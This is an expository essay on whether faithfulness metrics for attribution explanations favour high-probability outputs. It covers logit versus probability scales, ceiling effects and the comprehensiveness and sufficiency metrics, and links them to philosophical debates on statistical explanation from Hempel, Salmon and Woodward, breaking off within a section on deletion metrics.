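# Faithfulness and Plausibility of Explanations: Do Attribution Scores Reward High-Probability Behaviour?

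## What attribution scores measure, and why the scale matters

An attribution score is a number that measures how much one part of an input, or one component inside a model, contributed to a particular output. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence, the field that studies why machine-learning systems produce their outputs, compute these scores for image recognisers, text classifiers, credit models and chatbots. In a typical example, a classifier labels a film review "negative", and a heat map over the text shows the strongest colour on the word "boring".

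Researchers cannot read the correct explanation of an output directly from a large model's internals, so they grade these explanations with faithfulness metrics. For most of these metrics, they delete the words or pixels that the explanation ranks highest, run the model again, and record how far the probability of the original output falls. A large fall gives the explanation a better score. Because the score depends on a change in probability, explanations of outputs that were probable to begin with may score better than explanations of improbable ones, regardless of how accurate either is. This possible bias covers several distinct effects, some of which run in opposite directions.

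### From raw scores to probabilities

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as "positive" and "negative". For each class, the last layer of the network produces a raw score, the logit, which can be any number above or below zero. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_i)

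Here z_c is the logit of class c, and the sum runs over all classes. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to all three, for example, multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

A language model is a classifier whose classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its large vocabulary, and it runs once for each token it produces. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers often use log-probabilities, which can be added instead of multiplied.

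This repetition makes "the output" an ambiguous thing to explain. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of a model translating "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The French words already generated are part of the input and help to predict "noir", but the English word "black" accounts for its meaning. On 120 short factual questions, Nguyen found that 29% of the attribution went to the model's own earlier tokens and 25% to the question.

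### How the main methods assign credit

In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) describe every feature attribution as a list with one number per input feature. The methods differ in how they compute the numbers.

The oldest of the common methods for neural networks uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one input value changes. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computes it for every pixel of an image in a single backward pass through the network. A small change to a pixel with a large gradient changes the class score a lot. The method is weak where the output is flat. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although x is the only reason the output is 1.

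Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used that example to motivate integrated gradients. The user picks a baseline input that stands for the absence of evidence, such as a black image. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the real input x, adds up the gradients on the way, and multiplies by the distance each feature has travelled:

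score of feature i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The scores add up exactly to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the outputs at the real input and at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. They also prove that the straight line is the only path that treats interchangeable features alike. This guarantee is limited because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, each known uniqueness proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

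Occlusion masks or deletes one feature, runs the model again and records the change in output, so it needs no gradients. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) masks many random subsets of the features, then fits a simple linear model that predicts the output from which features were present. The weights of that linear model are the scores.

Shapley values come from the theory of how to share gains among cooperating players. Starting from a baseline, the method switches features on one at a time, measures how much each one changes the model's output, and averages over all possible orders. With many features there are too many orders to try, so in practice people use a sample of them.

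These methods can disagree even on a simple function. One example is the function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number because it is smaller at every point along the path. Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, conceded that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

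### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two properties of explanations that earlier work had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can easily have one without the other. For example, developers might attach a text generator to a classifier and train it on justifications that people wrote. The generator will learn to write sentences that people accept, but nothing in that training ties the sentences to what the classifier computed. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who reads it beside a prediction of reoffending and takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

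This worry is stronger for language models that explain their own answers. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* that training on human text and feedback makes these models good at giving coherent explanations but does not guarantee that the explanations match the computation behind the answers.

Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human ratings as a test of faithfulness, since anyone able to judge whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model. The explanation has to be tested against the model's behaviour instead. If a heat map marks certain words as important, erasing them should change the output, and erasing the others should not. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two standard metrics for text classifiers, measure these effects. Such tests assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts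 contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption but do not endorse it, and it can hold on one scale and fail on another.

So the tests are proxies, and different proxies can give different results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a recent thesis, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) trace much of the disagreement to the faithfulness requirement itself, which does not specify what an explanation claims about the model. They also point out, as most papers do not, that an evaluation measures the model only through a single number, usually the probability or the logit of the class that the model predicts. What follows depends on both the choice of number and the choice of the predicted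 class.

### Three routes by which probable outputs could gain

Deleting features can lower an output's probability only so far. The ceiling is the probability with the full input minus the probability with an empty one. If these are 0.9 and 0.1, even a perfect explanation can account for a drop of only 0.8. If the full-input probability is 0.3 instead, the limit is 0.2. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) calls this gap the null difference. Some attribution methods have the same limit built in. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, which means its attributions sum to exactly F(x) − F(x′), the model's output on the input minus its output on a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline where the output is close to zero, which makes the total close to the output's own probability.

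*TPA* (2025) is a method for detecting fabricated statements in answers that a language model writes from retrieved documents. Its scores for a token sum exactly to the token's probability, so an improbable token's scores have a small total. *TPA* presents this as an advantage because low probability is itself a sign of fabrication. That seems right for detection, but it would be a poor property in a tool meant to explain why a model did something unusual.

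An output with a high probability can still have a low ceiling. If its probability is 0.98 with the full input and 0.95 with an empty one, there is a difference of only 0.03 to explain.

**Credit for default outputs.** Some metrics delete all the words except those an explanation names, and score the explanation higher if the output's probability stays high. A model's default output, the one it gives when the relevant evidence is absent, stays probable after almost any deletion, so almost any explanation of it scores well, even one that names no words. Carton and colleagues found this in a classifier of personal attacks whose default answer was "no attack". These explanations score well because the output is probable on an empty input, which is different from being probable on the original input. Metrics that reward a fall in probability have the opposite effect, giving explanations of the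 default output low scores because its probability hardly falls.

**Explaining only the top output.** This is a matter of which outputs are selected, not how scores are calculated. Simonyan and colleagues drew their maps for the highest-scoring class. Carton and colleagues define their metrics on the most probable class. Nguyen explains answers produced by greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step. Each choice is reasonable, since people usually want to know why a model did what it did. But an explanation method can then build a good record without anyone testing it on lower-ranked outputs. A user worried about a harmful answer that appears once in a thousand samples learns little from that record.

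### The same feature at three starting points

The ceiling effect concerns the total. The effect of removing a single feature depends on the scale, as a small example shows. A two-class model gives the class of interest a logit z and holds the other class's logit at zero, so the probability of the class of interest is p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). One feature always adds 2 to z, and the test removes it from three inputs that differ only in how much other evidence they contain.

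| Logit, before and after | Probability, before and after | Fall in probability | Fall in log-probability | Fall in logit | Gradient p(1 − p) before removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 → 2 | 0.982 → 0.881 | 0.101 | 0.109 | 2 | 0.018 |
| 1 → −1 | 0.731 → 0.269 | 0.462 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.197 |
| −2 → −4 | 0.119 → 0.018 | 0.101 | 1.89 | 2 | 0.105 |

By construction, the feature adds the same amount to the logit in each row, but its effect on the probability varies. Removing it lowers the probability by 0.462 when the model is close to undecided and by only 0.101 when it is almost sure, because the curve from logit to probability is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. The fall is also 0.101 in the bottom row, where the output is unlikely. A single-feature test on the probability scale therefore favours undecided outputs over likely and unlikely ones, which it scores equally low.

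The log-probability has the opposite bias because it measures proportional change. The output in the bottom row loses 85% of its probability, while the output in the top row loses 10%, so the same feature appears about seventeen times as important for the unlikely output as for the likely one.

The last column gives the gradient of the probability with respect to the logit, p(1 − p). It also shrinks near certainty, but it describes only the slope at the starting point. Multiplying it by the feature's logit contribution of 2 predicts a fall of 0.035 in the top row, about a third of the actual fall, and 0.210 in the bottom row, about twice the actual fall. By deletion, the feature would look equally important in both inputs, but by gradient it would look six times as important for the unlikely output.

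### Which scale researchers use

Simonyan and colleagues used logits when they generated images to maximise the score of a class. They avoided probabilities because a class's probability can rise when the scores of other classes fall, even if its own score stays the same.

Logit gradients can be large even for a feature that has no effect on the output probabilities. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, consider a feature that raises every logit by the same amount. The softmax cancels this shift, so the probabilities stay the same however large the feature's logit gradient is. Two networks with identical output probabilities could therefore produce quite different heat maps.

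*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) reports that the raw logit of the target token in GPT-2 is around −100. A method whose scores must sum to that number ends up explaining an arbitrary offset. The paper's remedy is to subtract the average logit over the vocabulary, or to use the difference between two logits, as work on locating behaviours inside models often does. The two-class example avoided this problem only because it fixed the other logit at zero.

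Probabilities are immune to the constant, but their gradients fade near certainty. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) gives the exact relation for Grad-CAM, a method that draws heat maps from the late layers of an image network. If E_c is the logit heat map for class c, the probability heat map is

p_c × Σ p_k (E_c − E_k), summed over the other classes k.

The term in brackets contrasts the class with the other classes, which removes regions that support all classes equally. The factors outside the brackets shrink the whole map as p_c approaches 1. With two classes, these factors reduce to p(1 − p), which is the last column of the table.

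Papers disagree on whether to explain logits or probabilities. Lerma and Lucas suggest logits for methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, and probabilities for methods that add up gradients along a path. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports nearly the reverse, with the Grad-CAM family doing better on probabilities and the path methods on logits. For a LIME-style method, *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) fits a linear model to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), because a linear function suits an unbounded scale better than one bounded by 0 and 1. With two classes and the other logit held at zero, the log-odds equal the logit.

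The log-probability has a weakness too, and Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured its effect in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, which studies the related task of tracing a model's answer back to the training documents responsible for it. They trained a language model on invented facts so that they knew which documents had taught it each one. The usual training loss is the negative log-probability, and its gradient equals the log-odds gradient multiplied by 1 − p. When the model predicts a token with confidence, that factor is close to zero, so the token contributes almost nothing to the calculation, even if it states the fact being traced.

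In one setting, with 50 documents per fact and an equal number of misleading documents mixed in, a simple gradient method recovered 1% of the right documents. Switching to log-odds raised this to 35%, and also counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised it to 100%. The bias here was against probable tokens, and correcting it greatly improved recovery.

Changing the scale can also reorder the features within a single explanation. Nguyen applied integrated gradients to the logit, the log-probability and the probability of the same tokens and compared the rankings of the prompt's features. The rank correlations, where 1 means an identical order, were 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability.

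At any one input, the gradient of the probability is p times the gradient of the log-probability, so switching between them does not change the order of the scores. The lowest figure is possible because integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path, and p changes along the way, giving different parts of the path different weights. Lerma and Lucas had seen a hint of this in images, where moving from probability to log-probability barely altered the Grad-CAM map but visibly altered the map from a path method. Shapley values also depend on the scale. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) finds that a feature's score can change sign between the probability and the log-odds of the same model, and that the top feature can change too.

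### Removing one feature or all of them

The single-feature table and the ceiling effect support different conclusions. The example can be extended to a model with four features, each of which adds 2 to a logit that is −4 when all are absent.

| Features present | Starting probability | Fall after removing one | Fall after removing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.119 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.381 | 0.482 |
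| 3 | 0.881 | 0.381 | 0.863 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.101 | 0.964 |

Between the third row and the fourth, the output becomes more probable and the effect of removing one feature drops by almost three quarters, even though the probability has further to fall. Near certainty, removing any one feature has little effect because the other three keep the probability high.

With all four present, occlusion gives each feature 0.101, so the four scores add up to less than half of the total, 0.964. Shapley values and integrated gradients must sum to that total, and by symmetry each feature gets 0.241. Multiplying gradient by input gives 0.035. The methods disagree because the linearity assumption is false for this model's probability. It holds exactly for the logit, and on that scale all of these methods give each feature 2.

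Switching to logits does not remove the ceiling. The total available fall in the four rows is then 2, 4, 6 and 8. This difference is partly justified, since the fourth input contains more evidence than the first. It becomes a bias when someone takes the larger number as a sign of a better explanation.

That mistake can arise when a researcher compares scores across inputs, outputs or models, because their upper limits can differ. Two explanations of the same output, from the same model on the same input, have the same upper limit, so neither gains from it. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt et al., 2024) found upper limits averaging about 0.3 for one text classifier and 0.8 for another on the same reviews. Correcting for these limits changed the ranking of the models but barely changed the ranking of explanation methods within a model.

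Whether attribution scores reward high-probability behaviour depends on how much of the input the metric removes. As an output nears certainty, removing a single feature lowers its probability less, but the largest possible total drop grows with the starting probability if the default probability stays fixed. A confident output can therefore score low on a metric that removes one word at a time and high on one that removes the whole rationale.

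## Must an explanation make its outcome probable? The paresis case in philosophy

Long before attribution scores existed, philosophers of science disagreed about whether a good explanation of an event has to show that the event was likely. Carl Hempel thought it does, and Michael Strevens has defended a weaker form of this view. Richard Jeffrey and Wesley Salmon thought that an unlikely event can have as good an explanation as a likely one. More recent accounts define explanation through causes and counterfactuals, without using the probability of the outcome. That probability becomes relevant again, however, when someone measures a causal effect as a change in probability.

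### Hempel's requirement

Hempel (1965), in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science*, treated an explanation as an argument whose conclusion is the event in question. The premises include some particular facts and at least one law. If the law has no exceptions, the conclusion follows deductively: this crystal turned the flame yellow because it is a sodium salt, and all sodium salts turn a flame yellow. If the law is statistical, the premises can only make the conclusion probable. Hempel's example was a patient who recovered quickly from a streptococcus infection because he took penicillin, and almost all such infections clear up quickly after penicillin. This second type, inductive-statistical explanation, has the form

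P(G | F) = r, where r is close to 1
x is F
so, with probability r, x is G

The premises must be true and include all the relevant evidence. For instance, if the patient has a penicillin-resistant strain, the general recovery rate no longer applies to him.

Hempel counted statistical explanations as complete, rather than as deductive explanations with a piece missing, because quantum theory had made statistical laws basic to physics. The model also ties explanation closely to prediction, since anyone who had known the premises beforehand would have expected the event.

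### High probability without relevance

Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, gave examples that meet all of Hempel's conditions but explain nothing. In one, a man avoids pregnancy for a year because he has regularly taken his wife's birth control pills, and every man who regularly takes them avoids pregnancy. These premises are true and give the conclusion a probability of 1. Similarly, taking vitamin C does not explain why someone recovers from a cold within a week, because almost all colds clear up within a week with or without it.

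Salmon's remedy was to compare two probabilities instead of asking for one high one. The question "Why did this cold clear up within a week?" supplies a reference class A (colds) and an attribute B (clearing up within a week). In modern notation, a further fact C is statistically relevant to B within A if and only if

P(B | A, C) ≠ P(B | A)

For vitamin C the two sides are equal. For the pills both are 1.

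Carton and colleagues found credit for default outputs in their personal-attack classifier. This credit has the same structure as the birth control example, and Salmon's condition removes it.

Relevance alone lets in too much, as Salmon knew. A sudden drop in a barometer is statistically relevant to a storm but does not explain it. Salmon's answer was that a widespread fall in atmospheric pressure, D, "screens off" the barometer reading, C:

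P(B | A, C, D) = P(B | A, D) ≠ P(B | A, C)

Once the pressure is known, the barometer reading doesn't change the probability of a storm, so it isn't part of the explanation. Salmon hoped that such comparisons of probabilities would be enough, without a separate notion of cause.

### Paresis

In 1959, Michael Scriven attacked the requirement that an explanation make its outcome highly probable. Paresis is a late complication of syphilis that damages the brain. Only people with untreated latent syphilis develop it, and most of them never do. Woodward (2025), in *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation*, sets their probability of developing it at 0.25 for the sake of argument. A doctor who knows that Jones has untreated syphilis should therefore predict that Jones will not get paresis. If Jones does get it, the syphilis still seems to be the right explanation, although it left the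 outcome improbable.

Salmon's condition gives that result because paresis is much more common among people with untreated syphilis than among people in general. He also addressed the worry that syphilis is merely a necessary condition of paresis, and that necessary conditions are easy to find. A boy has to be born before he can become a delinquent, but his birth does not explain his delinquency. Untreated syphilis is different because it divides the class of people into those who have it and those who don't, while every boy has been born.

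A defender of Hempel can reply that syphilis is only part of an explanation, and that medicine may one day find the factor that decides which patients develop paresis. That may well be true of paresis. Salmon answered by changing the example to an alloy of uranium-238 and lead in which one atom decays during a particular minute. Learning that the atom was uranium helps explain the decay, since lead is stable. Yet a given uranium atom has only a tiny chance of decaying in a given minute, and according to physics there is no further factor to find.

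Another way to keep the requirement is to count more trials. A double six has a probability of 1/36 on one throw of two dice, but the probability of at least one in 25 throws is just over a half. Salmon accepted this as an explanation of why double sixes sometimes occur, but it does not explain why one occurred on a particular throw. Similarly, if a language model gives a harmful answer once in a thousand samples, enough sampling makes such an answer likely to appear, but this does little to explain what in the model or the prompt produced it.

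Salmon then gave up the requirement that an explanation raise the probability of its outcome. In his example, a game uses two pennies equally often, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. If a toss lands heads, learning that it came from the second penny lowers the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.1, but Salmon held that this still explains the result. He also added a third, fair penny, for which the probability stays at 0.5, and claimed that identifying it as the penny tossed explains heads too.

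That last case fits his own condition poorly, because the fair penny on its own makes no difference to the probability. For Salmon, it is enough that the division into pennies as a whole is relevant. He scored a division by multiplying the variance of its subclasses' probabilities by 4, which gives a scale from 0 to 1. The two-penny game scores 4 × 0.16 = 0.64, and the three-penny game about 0.43. Each score describes the whole game, so it is the same whether a toss lands heads or tails.

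### Do larger probabilities explain better?

Strevens calls the two camps elitists and egalitarians. Elitists hold that high probabilities explain better than low ones, or that only high ones explain. Egalitarians hold that the size of the probability makes no difference as long as it is correct. The penny game provides the best egalitarian argument. Someone who knows which penny came into play and how it is biased knows everything relevant to the toss, whether the likely or the unlikely side comes up. Salmon calls the view that only the likely result has an explanation a "peculiar prejudice".

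In *Probable Explanation*, Mellor (1976) accepted most of the criticisms of Hempel but kept the high-probability requirement. He insisted that the probabilities be objective, since people's expectations do not explain why coins land as they do. His example of a high objective chance was the chance of getting at least one tail in ten tosses, which is about 0.999 for a fair coin. When a language model samples directly from its output distribution, its token probabilities are also objective chances, because each is the chance that the program will pick that token.

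Strevens (2000), in *Do Large Probabilities Explain Better?*, strengthened the case for elitism with an argument from the history of statistical physics. In Woodward's reconstruction, a gas is confined behind a partition in a box and spreads out when the partition is removed. Statistical mechanics makes this overwhelmingly probable, and physicists took such behaviour as support for the theory because the theory explained it so well. The theory also gives a minute probability to the gas staying where it was. If small probabilities explained as well as large ones, the theory would have explained that outcome equally well, and the outcome would have supported it just as much. But physicists would obviously have counted it against the theory. Strevens takes the moderate position that improbable outcomes have explanations too, but worse ones.

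Clatterbuck answered him with an example from biology in *A Defense of Low-Probability Scientific Explanations* (2020). In the simple textbook model of eye colour, two brown-eyed parents who each carry a hidden blue-eye variant have a blue-eyed child with probability 0.25. Biologists favoured Mendel's theory because this probability is correct, and they did not think less of the theory because the probability is low.

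Woodward thinks that both sides have confused explanation with evidence, and he offers a case that is awkward for elitists. A coin lands heads six times in ten tosses. The hypothesis that it lands heads 90% of the time gives each of those heads a higher probability than the hypothesis that it is fair, so by elitist standards it would explain each of them better. But it is the worse hypothesis, because it gives six heads in ten tosses a probability of only about 0.011, against 0.205 for the fair coin. Rewarding probability one outcome at a time can therefore favour the wrong account of the process.

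Woodward's own conclusion is more radical than either camp's. He concludes that a theory such as quantum mechanics explains why an outcome has the probability it has, but that no probability below 1, however high, explains the outcome itself. He considers being told that an ice cube is melting because ice cubes in warm water almost always melt, and asks, "Why doesn't this just generalize my puzzlement?"

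One can resist that conclusion and still accept his separation of explanation from evidence, which seems right and weakens Strevens's argument. The separation matters even more for attribution scores. Physicists had to infer from observed behaviour whether statistical mechanics was true, so they naturally valued a theory that made the behaviour probable. A researcher explaining a classifier can read its probabilities directly and doesn't need a high probability as a sign that the account of the model is correct. The best reason for elitism in physics therefore gives little support to a metric that favours confident outputs.

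### Interventions

Woodward's alternative is based on dependence. In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997) and later work, he holds that an explanation identifies factors such that changing them would change the outcome. The change must be an intervention, which alters a factor X from outside, overriding whatever normally sets X, and affects the outcome Y only through X. Forcing a barometer's needle down is an intervention on the reading, and it does not bring on a storm, so the reading does not explain the storm. This settles Salmon's barometer case without a search for something that screens the reading off.

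For paresis, the relevant counterfactual is "If Jones had not had untreated syphilis, he would not have developed paresis." It is true because nothing else causes the disease, and it would be just as true if paresis struck 90% of untreated patients, or one in a thousand, instead of 25%. Interventionists agree with the egalitarians on this point but disagree with them about Smith, who has untreated syphilis and never develops paresis.

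| Cited fact and outcome | Probability of the outcome, given the fact | Does it explain, by high probability? | By statistical relevance? | By intervention? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated syphilis; Jones develops paresis | 0.25 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Untreated syphilis; Smith does not | 0.75 | Yes, if 0.75 is high enough | Yes | No |
| Birth control pills; a man does not become pregnant | 1 | Yes | No | No |

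The middle row is the best argument for interventionism. Hardly anyone would say that Smith escaped paresis because he had syphilis. Yet the high-probability criterion implies this if 0.75 is high enough, and the relevance criterion implies it too, since syphilis changes Smith's chance of staying healthy, even though it lowers it. Salmon accepted that the same fact could explain both an outcome and its opposite, although he admitted that this is counterintuitive. On Woodward's view it cannot, because an outcome does not depend on a factor that would equally have explained its absence.

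The measured size of an effect may still depend on the outcome's probability, even though the criterion does not. Curing the syphilis lowers the chance of paresis from 0.25 to zero. If paresis struck 90% of untreated patients, the fall would be 0.9. Syphilis is the only cause in both cases, and naming it is equally correct, but because of the ceiling effect, a metric that records the fall in probability gives the second explanation a score 3.6 times as high.

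Woodward adds a complication that applies to every score of this kind. Suppose Jones also has a second possible cause of paresis, which alone would give him a 0.1 chance of the disease, and the syphilis raises this to 0.35. Curing the syphilis would then lower his chance by 0.25, as before. But the other cause may have produced his paresis, so nobody can say that he would have stayed healthy without syphilis. The fall shows that his *chance* of paresis depended on the syphilis, but not whether his illness did. Similarly, scores for a language model that samples its tokens can explain why a token had a probability of 0.35, but not why the program drew that token rather than another.

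### Contrasts

Many why-questions ask why one thing happened rather than another, but leave the alternative unstated. The philosopher Peter Lipton asked why one man rather than another contracted paresis, and answered that only the first had untreated syphilis. The outcome that occurred is called the fact, and the alternative is called the foil. Lipton's difference condition requires an explanation to cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. If the second man also had untreated syphilis but did not develop paresis, citing syphilis no longer answers the question, although it is still a cause of the first man's illness.

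One man's paresis does not stop another from getting it, so, as Lipton pointed out, we cannot explain the contrast here by first explaining the fact and then showing that it ruled out the foil.

The argument for leaving the outcome's probability out of the criterion is that changing the foil changes the correct answer even though the first man's illness and its probability stay the same, so what matters is the relation between fact and foil. In a model with a softmax output, the logit difference between two tokens is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so it is the same for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 as for 0.02 and 0.01. Someone still has to choose the foil, and if they choose badly, the explanation will be correct but won't answer the intended question.

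*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) builds Lipton's condition into Halpern and Pearl's formal model of causes. It separates questions about an alternative that did not happen ("Why P rather than Q?") from questions about two actual cases that turned out differently, as with the two men.

### Two rock throwers

Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Her throw caused the bottle to break, but if she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later. The simplest counterfactual test checks whether the outcome changes when the supposed cause is removed. The bottle breaks with or without Suzy's throw, so the test fails to identify her throw as a cause.

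Neither of the older criteria does better. A law that bottles shatter when Billy throws at them makes the outcome certain, so Hempel's model would allow his throw as an explanation. Once Billy has thrown, the probability of a broken bottle is 1 whether or not Suzy throws, so her throw is not statistically relevant.

Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, define actual causes with structural equations, which state how each variable depends on others. For the bottle, there are three:

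- Suzy's rock hits if Suzy throws.
- Billy's rock hits if Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit.
- The bottle breaks if either rock hits.

Halpern simplified the definition in 2015. In that version, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions. First, X = x and the outcome both occurred. Second, there is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that changing X while holding that set at its *actual* values makes the outcome disappear. Third, X contains no superfluous parts. With an empty set, the second condition is the simple removal test. The other sets are what rescue Suzy:

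| Situation | Suzy's rock hits | Billy's rock hits | Bottle breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Yes | No | Yes |
| Suzy does not throw | No | Yes | Yes |
| Suzy does not throw; Billy's rock held at "does not hit" | No | No | No |
| Billy does not throw | Yes | No | Yes |

Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so the third row is a permitted test, and by that test Suzy's throw is a cause. No permitted test shows that Billy's throw is a cause, because the bottle breaks whenever Suzy's rock hits. The third row is physically odd because an accurate throw fails to arrive. This kind of test is easier to arrange inside a neural network, where an engineer can freeze one component at its recorded value and rerun the rest.

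The definition does not refer to how probable the outcome was. If Suzy's throws hit only one time in a hundred, her throw is still the cause on the day it hits. The argument for ignoring probability is that the definition concerns what happened on one occasion, and her usual record is evidence about other occasions. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that uses something close to probability, but applies it only to the hypothetical situations used in the test. A hypothetical situation counts only if it is at least as normal as the actual one. Oxygen is then not a cause of a house fire, since a house without oxygen is much less normal than a house on fire.

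If the two rocks arrive together and either would have been enough, the case is one of symmetric overdetermination. Removing one throw changes nothing, and there is no miss to hold fixed. The 2005 definition also allows tests at non-actual values, under certain restrictions, and it counts each throw as a cause. The 2015 version counts the pair of throws as the cause and each throw as part of it. Halpern's account of responsibility gives a factor a score of 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other changes needed before that factor becomes decisive. Each simultaneous thrower gets 1/2. A voter on the winning side of a 6–5 election gets 1, while a voter in an 11–0 election gets 1/6, because five other votes have to switch before that vote is decisive. Shapley values also give each thrower 1/2, but occlusion gives each of them zero.

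Hempel had also noticed overdetermination. In his example, a copper rod is heated and stretched at the same time. Heated copper lengthens under one law and stretched copper under another, so there are two complete explanations of why the rod got longer, but neither explains *how much* longer it got. Without the heat, the rod would still lengthen, but by less. A removal test therefore detects the heat's contribution only if it records the rod's length, not just whether the rod lengthened. Faithfulness metrics that track a probability, not just the predicted class, can likewise detect contributions that don't change the class.

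The advantage shrinks when each cause is strong on its own. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw independently at a bottle, and either hit breaks it. If each hits with probability 0.9, the bottle breaks with probability 0.99, and removing one thrower lowers this to 0.9, a fall of 0.09. If each hits with probability 0.3, removing one thrower lowers the probability from 0.51 to 0.3, a fall of 0.21. Each accurate thrower therefore gets less than half the score of each poor one, for the same reason that removing one of four features had little effect near certainty.

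## Deleting words from a text classifier: the empty rationale that scores well

The standard removal test for text classifiers comes from *ERASER*, a benchmark that DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) built from seven datasets, including film reviews, claims to check against Wikipedia and reports of clinical trials. In each dataset, people have marked the snippets that support the right answer, and these snippets are the human rationales. An attribution method's rationale is the set of words it scores highest. Comparing the two rationales tests plausibility, and deleting words from the text tests faithfulness.

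### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Let x be the full text, r the rationale, and ŷ the class that the model predicts for the full text. DeYoung and colleagues define two scores:

comprehensiveness = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without r)

sufficiency = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | r alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means that deleting the rationale removed much of the model's confidence. Sufficiency is better when it is low, since the rationale alone then gives nearly the original probability. Several later papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better.

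Suppose a classifier gives the review "Clever script, superb acting" a 0.95 probability of being positive. The scores below for three possible rationales use invented but realistic probabilities for the shortened texts.

| Rationale | Probability without it | Probability with it alone | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
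| "clever", "superb" | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| "script" | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.43 |

"Superb" is almost sufficient on its own, but it has low comprehensiveness because "clever" keeps the probability high after "superb" is deleted. A rationale that includes both words has higher comprehensiveness.

Scoring a rationale requires a limit on how many words it may contain. DeYoung and colleagues either set this limit to the average length of the human rationales in the dataset or average the scores over several lengths, a summary known as AOPC.

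The model's confidence on the full text, c, limits both scores, because each subtracts a probability from c and so lies between c − 1 and c. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that higher confidence leaves more room for a good comprehensiveness score and less for a good sufficiency score. At c = 0.95, the best possible comprehensiveness is 0.95 and the best possible sufficiency is −0.05. At c = 0.6, they are 0.6 and −0.4.

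The original results show why faithfulness had to be tested separately. On film reviews, attention weights (numbers inside the network that set how much each word contributes to the next layer) agreed better with the human rationales than LIME did, but LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, 0.187 against 0.129.

DeYoung and colleagues also scored randomly chosen words, which gave an early sign of trouble. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, random words had a sufficiency of 0.005, which is close to perfect and better than the 0.022 for attention and 0.031 for gradients. The comprehensiveness of random words was 0.000. The classifier was bad at this task, and its probabilities seem to have depended little on which words it received. On film reviews, where the classifier was good, random words had a much worse sufficiency of 0.330. DeYoung and colleagues did not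 claim to have found the best metrics, and they called how to measure faithfulness an open question.

### A perfect score for naming nothing

Carton and colleagues used these metrics to grade the human rationales themselves. They took six datasets, four of them from *ERASER*, and trained four kinds of model on each: logistic regression, a random forest, an LSTM (an older type of neural network for sequences) and RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. Their sufficiency is one minus the fall in probability, so higher is better, and they count any rise in probability as no change:

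sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | r alone))

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without r))

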